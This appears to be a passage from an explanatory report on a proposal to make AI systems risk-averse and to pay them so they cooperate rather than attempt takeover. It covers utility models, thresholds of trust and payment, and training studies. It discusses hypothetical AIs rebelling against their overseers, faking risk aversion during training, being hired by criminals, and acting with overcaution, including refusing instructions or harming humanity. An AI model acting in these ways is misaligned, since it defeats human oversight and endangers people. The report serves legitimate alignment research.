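The near-neutrality that Mikaelson and colleagues measured doesn't rule out such a deal. An AI with α at 0.000001 would value their 20-token gamble at $9.99995 if each token were worth a dollar (calculated here), so no test with small prizes could distinguish it from a risk-neutral AI. To detect such slight risk aversion, companies would have to test models with prizes in the millions.

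### The same offer under CRRA

Suppose instead that the AI has CRRA utility and already owns some wealth, which it keeps if its rebellion fails or if people don't pay. If we set that wealth to 1, rebelling gives it a 50 percent chance of gaining u(∞) − u(1), and cooperating gives it a 51 percent chance of gaining u(1 + x) − u(1). For γ above 1, the ū cancels out and the AI cooperates if

1 − (1 + x)^(1−γ) > 50/51, which gives x > 51^(1/(γ−1)) − 1

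The payment has to be 2,600 times the AI's wealth if γ is 1.5, 50 times if γ is 2 and about 6 times if γ is 3. The table shows how the necessary payment changes with the AI's trust in people, for a rebellion with a 50 percent chance of success.

| Payment needed, by the AI's trust (calculated here) | CARA, α = 0.01 | CRRA, γ = 1.5 | CRRA, γ = 2 | CRRA, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% sure of being paid | $622 | 251,000 × wealth | 500 × wealth | 21 × wealth |
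| 51% | $393 | 2,600 × wealth | 50 × wealth | 6.1 × wealth |
| 60% | $179 | 35 × wealth | 5 × wealth | 1.4 × wealth |
| 90% | $81 | 4.1 × wealth | 1.25 × wealth | 0.5 × wealth |

Log utility (γ = 1) has no upper bound, and the payment depends on the size of the prize. If rebelling could make the AI a trillion times richer and it trusted people 51 percent, they would have to offer it 58 percent of the prize (calculated here). CARA utility has an upper bound for every positive α, which is one of Thornley and MacAskill's reasons for preferring it.

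Their other main reason is that a CRRA agent becomes more willing to take a given risk as it gets richer. An AI with γ = 2 and $1,000 would need $50,000 to cooperate. It would then have $51,000, so at its next chance to rebel it would need $2.55 million, and at the one after that $130 million (calculated here). Each payment makes the next one 51 times as large, whereas a CARA agent needs the same $394 every time.

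These multiples depend on the AI keeping its wealth if it rebels and fails. An AI with γ = 2 would cooperate without payment if it would lose more than half of its wealth in a failed rebellion. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would do the same if it owned more than $69 and would lose all of it (both thresholds are calculated here). The threat of confiscation could therefore replace much of the payment under either utility function, if people could carry it out.

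CARA also makes training easier. To reward an AI for choosing as a CRRA agent would, trainers need to know how much it thinks it owns, what it expects to receive later, and whether it counts the money of other copies of itself as its own. None of this affects a CARA agent's choices.

Thornley and MacAskill also worry that a clever AI might reason its way out of risk aversion. Someone who dislikes a single favourable bet may be glad to take a thousand of them, because the wins and losses even out, and an AI with thousands of copies could reason the same way. This argument fails for a CARA agent, which refuses a bet with a random payoff X when the average of e^(−αX) is above 1. For n independent bets of this kind, the average is raised to the nth power, which puts it even further above 1, so the agent refuses the whole series too.

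### When no payment is enough

Under CARA, if the AI thinks that rebellion would succeed with probability p and that people would pay with probability q, the necessary payment is

x = (1/α) · log(q/(q − p))

This has no solution unless q is larger than p. Thornley and MacAskill accept that no payment would persuade an AI that is almost certain it would win. They reply that less confident AIs will probably come first, perhaps the same AI at an earlier stage of training. Such an AI couldn't rule out that an apparent chance to escape was a test, or that someone was watching. People could pay these earlier AIs to admit to having the wrong goals, or to help make later ones safe. Even an AI that was 95 percent sure of winning would cooperate for $321 if it was 99 percent sure of being paid (calculated here).

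Trust is therefore more important than money, and an AI has good reasons not to trust people. Developers control almost everything it sees, and they often make it fake offers in tests. A promise to pay in ten years might mean little if society is about to change completely. Thornley and MacAskill propose that people start paying AIs now, so that AIs can see a long record of kept promises. They also suggest public commitments, charitable trusts with a legal duty to pay AIs, and a channel reserved for real offers. Small payments help because an AI has less reason to doubt a promise of $394 than a promise of half the universe.

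If developers can hire an AI cheaply, though, so can others. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an outsider whom the AI trusts less than its developers can't win it over even by offering the whole universe. But if the AI were 51 percent sure that its developers would pay and 52 percent sure that a criminal would, the criminal could hire it for $395 however much the developers offered (calculated here). The proposal therefore works only if developers are the most trustworthy people the AI deals with, and they may not be.

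### Too much caution

A more risk-averse AI isn't always safer. If its α is above about 0.07 (a threshold calculated for this report), it would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. Thornley and MacAskill use the same example to explain why they wouldn't set α much higher.

CARA utility also has no lower bound. With α at 0.01, being $2,000 in debt has a utility of about −485 million, while unlimited wealth has a utility of 1. The AI would give up an almost certain fortune to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that debt. If it cared about human welfare in the same way, it might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill admit that such an AI might even try to wipe out humanity to rule out something worse.

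They reply that payment helps with this too, because the AI could use its money to make a catastrophe less bad by its own standards. If it were 50 percent sure of being able to spend its pay in a catastrophe, it would obey instructions that roughly doubled the risk. At 90 percent, it would accept a tenfold increase. But it would have to be 99.9 percent sure to obey an instruction that raised a tiny risk a thousandfold. They therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and to train AIs to follow instructions within limits instead.

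An AI with this attitude would also be a poor choice to manage anyone's money. One question in a test of CARA with α at 0.01 involves two gambles that each lose $70,000 if they fail. The correct answer is to take an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 over a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000, which hardly any investor would do. Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be this cautious only about its own resources. Its pay could be tied to results so that it is risk-neutral with a client's money, just as hedge funds use bonuses to make cautious traders bolder.

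### Can training instil risk aversion?

That question comes from a test by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained language models on small gambles and found that their risk aversion partly carried over to astronomically large ones. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different method on four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote a short description of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula, and trained each model to behave as if it were always given that description. The training did not include the test's multiple-choice format.

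Models that weren't trained on the test's format still did about as well on its main questions as models that were. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer task, the best Qwen versions without that training chose the target answer 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the models trained on the test format. For the Gemma models, training on the test format worked as well or better.

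Getting the degree of risk aversion right was harder. With α at 0.01, an AI should value an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. On questions close to indifference, the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time. All four models also came to favor immediate rewards more strongly, which could make delayed payments more expensive. An AI that discounts at 10 percent a year would need to be promised $633 in five years, but one that discounts at 30 percent would need about $1,460 (the second figure is calculated here). Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in how much the models sought power.

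These results are encouraging but limited. Thornley is an author of both studies, the models in the character-training study are fairly small, and the gambles were hypothetical. Nobody can safely test what an AI would do with a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but even the largest of these is far smaller than what an AI could gain from a takeover.

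An AI that already wanted to take over could also pretend to be risk-averse until its training was finished, and Thornley and MacAskill concede that their method would then fail. They hope to instil risk aversion before an AI is able to pretend. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. They also point out that the training doesn't have to hit an exact target, since any α within a 10,000-fold range would allow a deal. The AI could even keep the wrong goals, as long as it preferred a likely salary to a smaller chance of controlling the universe.
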